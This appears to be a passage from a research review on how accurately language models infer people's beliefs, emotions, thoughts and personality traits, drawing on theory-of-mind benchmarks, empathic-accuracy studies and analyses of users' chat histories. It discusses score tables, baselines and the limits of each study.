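GPT-4o named states about as well as the students or better, but scored 21 to 33 points lower than them on questions about how states change and influence one another. The naming questions are easier than they look, because a careful reader can rule out some answers by their type. If the question is what Angela believes in a scene, for example, the wrong options include her emotion, intention and action from that scene. The student scores are also an unreliable basis for comparison. Their standard deviation on naming actions was 26 points,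 so some students were probably much more careful than others.

Part of GPT-4o's difficulty was finding the right passage in a long text. In stories with seven scenes, it correctly answered 56% of the questions about the step from scene 1 to scene 2, but only 26% of those about the step from scene 3 to scene 4. When Xiao and colleagues removed everything after scene 4, its accuracy on the later step rose to 47%. An assistant could have similar trouble with a mood that changed halfway through a long conversation.

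Some correct answers were also lucky. Xiao and colleagues grouped each question about a change in a character's state of mind with questions about the states involved. GPT-4o got the change right in 29% of the groups about beliefs, but in more than half of those it got at least one of the underlying states wrong. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its overall score slightly, to 61.1%.

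### From naming a state to using it

Correctly identifying a person's state of mind is of little use if an assistant then ignores it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they identify, with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%.

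| Correct answers | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

As on the apartment questions, scores far below 50% suggest a consistent mistake. The models answer as if Mary knew what the reader knows. In another example, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

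The high awareness scores in the first column may overstate what the models understood. The main character is unaware in every story, so a program that always answered "no" would get 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness but only 22.1% on behaviour, so it seems more likely to have defaulted to "no" than to have understood Mary's state of mind. The gap between naming a state and using it may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, because some models may never have inferred the state.

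Models scored much higher when reminded of their own answer about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgement. The reminder adds no outside information, so a developer could build it in by having an assistant state what the user knows before it replies.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether models cannot apply what they infer, or can but don't. They gave three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, several kinds of help and compared each model's scores with its own unaided score, not with human scores. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama scored 99.4% on questions about awareness and 28.9% on questions about behaviour. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and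 adding brief training on answered questions from similar stories raised it to 69.7%.

Most of the improvement therefore needed no training. But adding answered examples to Llama's prompt raised its behaviour score to 66.0% and lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If Llama had an intact general ability that only needed prompting, both scores should have risen. The same method raised Llama's score on a sample of DynToM from 19.7% to 32.6%. GPT-oss scored about 13% with or without help, which is roughly what guessing would give on questions with seven or eight options.

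Even unaided scores depend on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same judgement questions, about twice the score that Saxena and colleagues found.

### Forecasting a dialogue

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. In one task, a model reads part of a dialogue and picks the speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or level of trust from four options. In the other, it reads a description of those six states instead of the dialogue and picks the matching continuation from four options.

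| Correct answers across the three kinds of dialogue | Naming the state | Picking the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94% | 6–13% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3 Pro did well on both. When the researchers altered the description so that no continuation fitted, it correctly chose "none of the above" 80% to 95% of the time, so it wasn't just recalling the answers.

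The other scores don't show that these models are bad at forecasting conversations, because GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations to closely resemble the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%. Scores also rose as the researchers restored more of the conversation, which an assistant would normally have. *ThoughtTrace* is closer to ordinary use because the models saw the conversation. In that study, users' private notes improved predictions of their next message.

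The human baselines are weak. Three crowd workers scored 24% to 32% on naming states, about what guessing would give, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that the workers' concentration wavered. Professional reviewers agreed closely on the answers to these questions, so people can do the task. On picking continuations, a counsellor got 20 out of 20, while an expert co-author and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. With so few questions, a score of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%.

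### Acting on other minds

GPT-5 did much better when it had to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 40 people to give characters certain beliefs by moving the characters and objects around. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a player can bring both of them there, send Liam out and then move Ava elsewhere. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, although its success varied more from one setting to another.

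On tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when acting as when answering questions about equivalent stories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success when acting were about one-eighth of the odds when answering questions. For example, if it answered 80% of the questions correctly, it would succeed at about 33% of the tasks. The difference between acting and answering questions therefore varies widely between models, and GPT-5's trouble with Mary and the mouldy chips may be partly specific to that test.

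In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play repeated games against computer opponents. GPT-5 did about as well as people in one game, and in another it adapted to more sophisticated opponents better than people did. But a model can play well without predicting its opponent accurately. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned far more points when it had to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, even though its predictions were right less often than chance.

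### Competence or skill at tests

Kosinski argues that either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the tests need rethinking for people as well as models. He accepts the tests. De Haan and colleagues defend a similar view and attribute the failures that Ullman found to a lack of robustness. They argue that models already had most of the necessary skill but odd wording could make them fail, and that training them to reason has made such failures less common.

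Ullman argues that we can trust a test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because we also consider how each of them probably arrived at the answer. A model may have read many versions of the story about John, while a four-year-old hasn't. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends the approach used in research on animals, where scientists try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and build a case from many kinds of evidence.

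That evidence now favours a position between the two views: the better models can reason about characters' beliefs, but whether they do depends heavily on how the question is put. Memorised stories can't easily explain how GPT-5 arranges for characters to hold false beliefs across hundreds of tasks. But o1-preview's 36% on true beliefs and the effect of a one-line reminder are hard to explain if models have a general ability that they apply whenever it is needed.

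These tests don't measure how accurate a model would be about a real person. A story's author, like the program behind *Mind2Dialogue*, chooses the state of mind first and then writes lines to match. Suppose an author has 90% of anxious characters and 5% of calm ones say that they dread going to work. If the two states are equally common, a reader who sees that line can be about 95% sure that the character is anxious. If only 30% of anxious people and 10% of calm people would say it in real life, the same line would justify only 75% confidence, and most anxious people wouldn't say it.

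Tests that use real conversations can still have this problem. In DialToM, GPT-4o inferred the speakers' states and human reviewers approved the answers. A model that scores 98% almost always gives the approved answer about what a counselling client was feeling, but the client may have felt something else.

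## Inferred thoughts and feelings compared with people's own reports

The obvious way to find out what a counselling client felt is to ask the client. Several research groups have similarly asked people to report what they were thinking or feeling at a given moment, then checked how closely an observer's guesses matched those reports. People can be wrong about themselves, but nobody else is better placed to report a passing thought.

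### Ickes's method

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues published the best-known version of this test in 1990. It measures empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's account of someone's thoughts and feelings matches that person's own report:

1. Two people talk while a camera records them.
2. Each of them watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was.
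3. Each watches again. This time the recording stops at the moments the other person marked, and the viewer writes down what that person was probably thinking or feeling.
4. Coders compare every guess with the report and award points, for example from 0 for a different meaning to 3 for the same one.
5. The researchers add up the points and divide by the highest possible total.

In a common variant, people who weren't part of the conversation watch the recording, so many observers can make guesses about the same person.

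Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, give an example of the scoring, which uses a scale from 0 to 2. One student had reported being "BORED!" An observer who guessed that the student was interested got 0 points, one who guessed "calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1, and one who mentioned boredom and discomfort got 2. A total score of 20% could therefore mean that an observer got one guess in five fully right, or two in five half right.

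### How accurate people are

In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers average about 20% and close friends about 30%. Married couples do about as well as close friends or slightly better. In *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, Epley quotes Ickes as putting both groups at up to 35%. Someone who knows only the general theme of the conversation gets about 5%. Ickes has rarely seen anyone score above 60%.

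Hall and Schmid Mast found similar numbers. Their 197 observers guessed what six students had been thinking or feeling in 16 short clips from arguments about influential films, and scored 21% on average. To estimate the score for blind guessing, the researchers shuffled the answers of 17 observers so that each guess was matched with the wrong clip. The shuffled answers scored 6%.

Different groups of observers received different versions of the clips. The table shows the scores of those who had the usual instruction to infer both thoughts and feelings.

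| What observers received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Video with sound | 28% |
| Sound only | 28% |
| Written transcript | 19% |
| Silent video | 13% |

Observers who could both see and hear a person did not score measurably higher than those who could only hear them, but observers who could not hear the voice scored about a third lower. A language model reading a transcript of speech has the same disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller in a text chat, because the user knows that the model will receive only their words.

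Some people are also much harder to read than others. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 American students watched interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East, and averaged only 9% at inferring the men's thoughts. Those thoughts often had little to do with what the men were saying. One man was thinking about a motto he had recently come up with while he told the interviewer that he didn't like to describe himself.

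Students guessed more accurately when they stayed close to the man's words, and also when they relied on stereotypes about Middle Eastern men. Hodges and Kezer had expected the stereotypes to mislead them, but the ones students listed were milder than expected, and more were neutral than negative. A language model has learned many such generalisations, so it could beat the 6% baseline without noticing anything particular about the person.

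People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Epley describes an experiment in which couples predicted each other's answers to 20 questions about their attitudes. Random guessing would have got about 3 exactly right. The couples, who had been together for ten years on average, got 4.9 right and believed they had got 12.6.

Ickes told Bye, however, that when observers got feedback on their guesses about someone, their accuracy for that person rose by about 10% within a single session. This is some evidence from human observers that it is worth checking guesses against the truth and revising them.

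### Emotional stories read from transcripts

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately language models and people judge others' emotions. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini read transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives, while 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models judged the storytellers' positive and negative emotions at least as accurately as the students did.

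This result is striking because the students who watched the videos could also see the storytellers' faces and hear their voices. Oded and colleagues conclude that emotion can be judged accurately from words alone, and that people may not make full use of the words they hear.

But a model could match the students without being very accurate or understanding the individual storyteller. Someone describing a parent's funeral was probably sad, and a model can guess that from the event. Cases in which the storyteller felt something unusual, such as relief, are more informative. A model that always predicts the typical reaction would get those cases wrong, but it could still outscore students whose ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the story.

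Models do even better on questions with fixed answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. These tests measure knowledge about emotions, but answers are not scored against real people's reports of what they felt.

### How speakers come across and how they feel

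Most collections of emotional speech contain ratings from outside observers and none from the speakers. A model trained on these ratings learns how speakers seem to others, which may differ from how they feel.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips, then tested how well these models, and some ready-made language models, predicted speakers' ratings of their own feelings. The ratings covered valence (how negative or positive the person felt) and activation (how calm or excited).

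The recordings came from two datasets, MuSE and IEMOCAP. MuSE contains 273 unacted monologues, and the speakers rated themselves right after each one. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and the study used 2,411 short segments that the speakers had rated later, while watching the recordings. The table gives the concordance with the speakers' own ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Agreement with speakers' own ratings | MuSE: valence | MuSE: activation | IEMOCAP: valence | IEMOCAP: activation |
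|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Audio model trained on podcasts | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-20B, reading transcripts | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

On the MuSE monologues, gpt-oss-20B (an open model from OpenAI) judged valence, or how positive or negative the speakers felt, about as well as human observers did. Neither did well, probably in large part because the speakers showed little of what they felt. In tests by El-Tawil and colleagues, another text model, ModernBERT, scored 0.64 against observers' ratings of valence but only 0.31 against the speakers' own. Testing it only against observers' ratings would therefore roughly double its apparent accuracy at judging how speakers feel.

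Both people and models did very poorly at inferring activation on MuSE. Results were better on IEMOCAP, possibly because the speakers rated themselves while watching a recording, so they saw what an observer sees, and because acted emotions are meant to be visible.

Valence became much easier to predict when the content mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate each sample's personal significance from 1 to 5, based on factors such as whether the speaker was describing a real or a hypothetical event. On MuSE, the model's concordance with speakers' own valence ratings was near 0 for samples at levels 1 and 2, 0.49 at level 4 and 0.8 at level 5. On IEMOCAP, it rose from about 0.25 to 0.7.

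The increase may occur because people express their feelings more openly when they talk about things that matter to them. But part of the increase could occur because concordance rises when the true ratings vary more, even if the model's errors stay the same size. For example, if a model's guesses equal the speakers' true ratings plus random errors with a variance of 4, and the true ratings have a variance of 1, the concordance is 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.33. If the true ratings have a variance of 4 instead, the concordance is 2 × 4 ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.67.

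Significant stories may well vary more in valence, because they include both weddings and funerals. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP), but this doesn't rule out wider variation, since very happy and very unhappy stories would cancel out.

Whichever explanation is right, a model could use the rating of significance to decide when to rely on its guess about how someone feels and when to ask them, because the rating can be made from the text alone.

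### Private notes from people using chatbots

ThoughtTrace, a study by Jin and colleagues, is the closest of these tests to the conditions an assistant works in. Each of the 1,058 participants had up to ten minutes with a chatbot for each of two everyday tasks. They could privately note their reason for any message they sent and their reaction to any reply, and they wrote 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations.

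Jin and colleagues then asked three models to infer the notes. To infer a reason, a model read the conversation up to and including the user's message and wrote one sentence in the user's voice explaining why the user had sent it. To infer a reaction, the model read the conversation up to the chatbot's reply, plus the user's next message if there was one.

A different model graded each guess against the real note. A 1 meant that the guess contradicted the note or had no meaningful overlap with it, a 3 meant that it captured part of the note but not its core, and a 5 meant that it had the same meaning as the note.

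| Average grade, from 1 to 5 | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average of the three models | 2.93 | 2.54 |
| The user's own message | 3.22 | 2.00 |

The last row comes from a separate check, in which GPT-5.4 graded how much of each note also appeared in a message from the user. For reactions, this was the message after the reply. The comparison is rough because the grading instructions were similar but not identical. It suggests that a model could have matched its score on reasons by repeating the user's message. On reactions, the models added something beyond what the user wrote next.

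It's hard to say how bad these grades are. The study didn't ask people to guess the same notes, so it can't show that models are worse at this than people. It also has no baseline like Hall and Schmid Mast's shuffled answers. The missing baseline matters most for reactions, because 72% of them were plain approval. A program that always wrote "I'm happy with this answer" would be at least partly right much of the time, and some of the 2.54 may come from such guesses.

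The format also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had to commit to a single sentence even when the conversation fitted several explanations. A model could not report, for example, that a user was 60% likely to be pleased and 40% likely to be annoyed.

### Where the guesses went wrong

Jin and colleagues describe four guesses that got the lowest grade. In two, the model gave a sensible reason for the message but not the one in the note. A student working on a timetable with the chatbot mentioned that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the student wanted advice on handling interruptions. According to the note, the student had felt close to a solution, then remembered another big problem and shared it to get a more personal plan.

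Both explanations could easily be true, so a grade of 1 seems harsh. People usually have several reasons for saying something, from the immediate (getting advice on interruptions) to the more general (making the plan fit), and in a note they record whichever one came to mind.

The other two guesses were wrong about the user's mood. One user asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, got a detailed recipe that included microwaveable rice, and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user's own note was full of praise for the detail in the answer.

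In the last case, a user asked for a three-day workout plan. The reply also included a list of tips and nutrition advice, with a target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories a day. The user then asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview guessed that the user was satisfied with the workout and now wanted a meal plan, but the user had written, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition."

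Most people would probably have made the same mistake, since the user's next message asked for more of what they were annoyed about. That message fits Gemini's guess better than it fits the truth, so an assistant that tested its hypothesis by waiting to see what the user did next would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

Users often kept their dissatisfaction to themselves. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 instances of it in the notes but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. An assistant that relies on complaints would miss about half of the cases, even if it recognised every complaint.

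### What the notes add, and what they leave out

Supplying the notes also raised the models' scores for predicting users' next messages by 9 points out of 100. Jin and colleagues report this as a 41.7% improvement because they measure it relative to the models' low score without notes. They also used only notes that a language model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for quality, so the gain from a typical note would probably be smaller.

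An accurate note could even make the prediction worse. One user who wanted to learn the piano noted that a reply had too many bullet points. Given this note, Gemini predicted that the user would complain about the formatting, but the user steered the conversation back to classical music and jazz without ever mentioning it. To predict what someone will say, a model also has to predict which thoughts they will keep private.

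The notes were also useful for training. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies, guided either by users' chat messages or by the notes on their private reactions, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the rewritten replies. On a test of following instructions, it won 47.9% of comparisons after training with the notes and 44.0% after training with the messages. Some of the difference may be because the notes revealed more than twice as many replies to fix.

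Jin and colleagues warn that asking for notes can change what people think. People who know they will have to explain themselves may form clearer intentions and stronger opinions than usual, and their notes may differ from the thoughts they had. The notes also include only what users were aware of and could put into words. Participants were paid volunteers, more often young and university-educated than the general public, and were told that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes.

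Participants also chose what to comment on, and at least about 40% of the 17,058 messages had no note. Thoughts that were vague or hard to explain are probably underrepresented, which would make the notes easier to infer than thoughts in general.

### Why models match people on stories but miss the notes

The models' guesses in ThoughtTrace look much worse than GPT-4's in the study by Oded and colleagues. Weaker models can't be the reason, because those in ThoughtTrace were much newer than GPT-4. The tasks differ in what the observer has to infer, how much the other person is trying to convey, and how researchers score the answer.

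Judging what someone feels is easier than working out what they are thinking, because there are far fewer possible answers. If an observer guesses someone's mood at random on a scale from 1 to 9, and all moods are equally common, the guess will be within one point of the truth 31% of the time. A random guess about what someone is thinking will almost never be close. In an example from Hodges and Kezer, an observer who knows that a woman in a bar feels happy still doesn't know whether she is glad that work is over or pleased that someone is flirting with her.

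The form of the answer seems to affect accuracy more than whether the observer is inferring a thought or a feeling. When Hall and Schmid Mast asked observers to describe both in their own words, feelings were no easier to infer than thoughts. Telling a user "you're annoyed because I changed the file you told me to leave alone" is harder for an assistant than only estimating how annoyed the user is.

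Researchers have nevertheless used "empathic accuracy" for both kinds of task. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes a second method, in which observers watch a video and move a slider to show how positive or negative they think the speaker feels. Their accuracy is usually the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's own. The paper cites a study that tested the same people with this method and with Ickes's, and found no correlation between the two scores. A person who tracks changes in someone's mood well may therefore be no better than average at saying what is on that person's mind, and the same could be true of a model.

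Oded and colleagues also changed their term for the models' ability between versions of their paper. The abstract of the preprint, *Reading Between the Lines*, uses "empathic accuracy", while the published abstract mostly uses "emotional appraisal". The second term is safer because the models judged the storytellers' emotions and didn't have to infer their thoughts.

The other person's goal may matter just as much. People who tell an emotional story usually want the listener to understand how they felt, and they choose their words accordingly. Someone who asks a chatbot for a workout plan is trying to get the plan, so they have little reason to mention that the last answer was too long, and even less to explain why they are asking. This explanation fits the finding that models predicted speakers' feelings best when the speakers were talking about something that mattered to them.

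Differences in scoring add to the gap. Oded and colleagues compared models with students, so a model could do well on a hard task by making fewer mistakes than the students did. Jin and colleagues graded models against the notes alone. If a score of 1 counts as 0% and 5 as 100%, the models averaged 48% for reasons and 39% for reactions, which is more than the 20% to 35% that people get with Ickes's method. But a user's reason for sending a message is usually close to the message itself, whereas the people in Ickes's recordings may be thinking about anything, so the higher scores don't show that models read minds better than married couples do.

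In a fair comparison, people and models would guess the same notes, the same coders would grade both, and shuffled answers would serve as a baseline. Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. Models can judge the emotions in a personal story from text alone about as well as students can. When a user is just trying to get something done, a model's one-sentence guess at their thoughts typically captures part of them but misses the main point.

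## Inferring traits and experiences from long message histories

The models in the ThoughtTrace study worked from a single conversation of ten minutes or less. An assistant that someone has used for a year may have thousands of their messages. Extra messages should reduce random errors, since one odd remark counts for little among hundreds. They won't help with things the person never writes about, or with the kinds of messages a model consistently misinterprets.

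### From 20 Facebook posts to 200

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the personality of 1,000 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire. The models read each person's 200 most recent posts in batches of 20 and rated every batch from 1 to 5 on five traits. The researchers then averaged each person's ratings.

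These averages correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26). More posts gave better results, but most correlations came close to their maximum well before 200 posts.

Simple averaging would produce this pattern. If every batch is equally informative, then

correlation from k batches = c × √(k × ρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

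where ρ is the correlation between ratings of two batches from the same person, and c is the correlation that an unlimited number of batches would reach. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and ten batches give a correlation of 0.31. One batch would then give 0.19 and five would give 0.28. Going from 200 posts to 2,000 would raise the correlation only to 0.34.

Averaging removes errors that vary between batches, such as the effect of one gloomy week, but not errors common to every batch. For example, a shy person who posts only about parties will look outgoing whether the model reads 20 posts or 2,000.

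The models also never saw two batches together, which limited what they could learn from a longer history. Newer models can read all 200 posts (about 3,400 words) at once and might notice, for example, that someone announces a new hobby every month and never mentions the previous one.

People with much more information about a user don't necessarily judge personality better than GPT-4. For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30 on average, about the same as GPT-4's ratings in the full sample. The short questionnaire probably understates what the friends knew, and 68 people is a small sample.

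### Personality in ChatGPT histories

People write differently to an assistant than to their friends. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) of ETH Zurich collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, an average of 93 each. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three categories on each of the same five traits.

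Geekweek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować* reports accuracy from 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the type of data. How good these figures are depends on how many users were in each category. If the three categories were equal in size, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so 35.0% would be barely better than chance and 61.8% much better. But if 60% of users were in one category, always picking it would do almost as well as the best result.

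Cögendez and colleagues claim only that accuracy was better than random "in multiple cases". Their example is extraversion, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline for conversations about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, so with a baseline of 33.3%, accuracy would be 48%, and the model would still be wrong about more than half of the users.

Press accounts disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest. *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, as the easiest. Both could be right if one account ranked traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement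 over the baseline. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a model can have high raw accuracy on agreeableness without inferring much about any individual.

Desmarais and Geekweek both report that accuracy was higher with longer histories, but neither gives the size of the difference. The amount of text may not be the only reason, since people who use ChatGPT heavily may also discuss more personal subjects with it. The extraversion result suggests that what people discuss matters a great deal. A long history of requests for spreadsheet formulas probably reveals little more about a person than a short one.

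A model can therefore learn more about a person from a short conversation on the right subject than from a long message history. When Peters and colleagues told a chatbot to probe for personality traits, 15 messages per person were enough for a correlation of about 0.44. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study in which models used only a few words from participants to predict their personality and daily emotions at least as accurately as the people closest to them did.

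### Conclusions that come too early

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured the effect of history length directly by giving Llama-3.3-70B more and more of the same person's messages. They used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender. The model inferred each person's country, gender and age bracket from the first 5% of the remaining messages, then the first 10%, and so on up to all of them.

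These are facts about a person, not states of mind or personality traits, but they have the advantage of a fairly certain right answer.

| | Correct with the full history | Correct if the model always gave the most common answer | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 5% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 5% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% | 70% |

The last column shows how much history the model needed before it gave the right answer and kept giving it, counting only users it ended up getting right. The smallest amount tested was usually enough for country and gender, but age required much more.

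An early answer can be right without much evidence. A model that guesses everyone is a man until something suggests otherwise is right about every man from the start. Llama seems to have leaned this way, since it needed a median of 5% of the history to infer gender correctly for men and 20% for women.

Even with the full history, Llama labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and didn't identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male, fluent English as a sign that they lived in the United States, and an interest in recent technology as a sign of youth. If a woman regularly asks about Linux, a longer history gives a model that reasons this way more reason to label her a man.

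Some information does keep accumulating as a message history grows. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of all messages before they removed anything, and on average, 52% of a person's disclosures came in the first half of their history. Doubling the history therefore gives a model about twice as many things the user has said outright.

Only about 4% of all messages disclosed something about the user's mental state, personality or mood. Many of these disclosures also go out of date. A complaint about work from March is useful for judging someone's personality but is weak evidence of how they feel in June. Old messages can still help a model interpret a new one, because "fine." means something different when it comes from someone who usually writes three cheerful paragraphs.

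### A month of private messages

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, tried to infer experiences closer to states of mind. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires about the past month. Ten open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then predicted the adolescents' answers from the messages.

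The donated archives contain about 2.41 million messages and span a median of two years, but the models had access only to the 30 days that each person's questionnaires covered. The study therefore tests what a month of private conversation reveals, and can't show whether two years would reveal more.

Ding and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the messages:

- **Raw messages.** The model reads the whole month in batches.
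- **Structured notes.** The model takes notes on up to 25 conversations, chosen by length, recency and how much the participant wrote, and combines them into a profile.
- **Search by questionnaire wording.** A search program uses the text of each questionnaire item to find relevant excerpts, with a limit of 24 excerpts per questionnaire.
- **Search by probes.** The same program searches for phrases that people might use in a chat, such as "can't sleep because they keep" doing something. A language model writes these phrases in advance.

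Searching by probes gave the best results overall. The table shows averages across the ten models. The last column divides the spread of the predicted scores by the spread of the real ones, so a value below 1 means the models made people look more alike than they were.

| Questionnaire | Closeness with probes | Correlation with questionnaire wording | Correlation with probes | Relative spread with probes |
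|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Negative peer experiences | 91.6% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Sleep disturbance | 73.9% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Social comparison | 83.3% | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| Social support | 69.4% | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −0.13 | −0.23 | 0.55 |

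The models could tell participants apart to some extent on the first three questionnaires, but not at all on the other five. Even the best correlation, 0.38, is modest. If scores follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen participants in the right order about 62 times in 100.

The negative correlations may be due to chance. With about 80 participants, if the true correlation were zero, the measured correlation would fall between −0.22 and 0.22 about 95% of the time. For social support, Ding and colleagues suggest the negative correlation could be real because people who get many supportive messages may be the ones who need help most.

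Social comparison is the clearest case of predictions that are close to the truth but don't differentiate between people. The questionnaire has 11 statements, such as "I always like to know what others in a similar situation would do", and each person's score is their average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. A closeness of 83.3% means the predictions were off by 0.67 points on average. If real scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, guessing the average for everyone would be slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.64 points, or a closeness of 84%.

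The models did something similar. Their predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores, staying near the middle, where most people are, and the variation didn't match the real differences between participants. A participant with a real score of 2.2 might get a prediction of 3.5, while one with a real score of 4.2 gets 3.2. Both errors are tolerable on a five-point scale, but the predictions rank the two participants in the wrong order.

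### Support offered and support felt

Ding and colleagues also analysed 204 of the explanations the models wrote while making their predictions, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. A typical mistake was to assume that a participant felt supported because someone had offered support.

In one case, the messages showed friends listening, replying kindly and offering practical help. The model treated this as direct evidence of support and predicted a high score, 3.8 out of 4, but the participant had reported 0. In another, a model predicted the highest possible score for belonging, 7, based on affectionate emojis and plenty of back-and-forth conversation, but the participant had reported 2.

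Predictions could also be too low. One model treated several of a participant's supportive exchanges as casual, or as cases where the participant was giving support. It predicted 0, but the participant had reported 3.2.

Ding and colleagues conclude that models do better on things that happen in the messages, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm, than on how the participant experienced them. This fits the belonging and sleep results, but the wording of two questionnaires complicates it. The support items are mostly about how often a friend or follower posted or messaged, for example "to help me through a problem", which is largely about what happened. The models also did comparatively well on the discrimination items, which are about whether the participant *felt* discriminated against.

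Another possible explanation is that some evidence is more distinctive. Slurs and mentions of suicide are uncommon in most conversations, so they help distinguish one participant from another. Kind words are probably common in nearly everyone's messages, including those of people who feel alone. The support questionnaire also counts public posts, but the models saw only private messages.

### Three causes of failure

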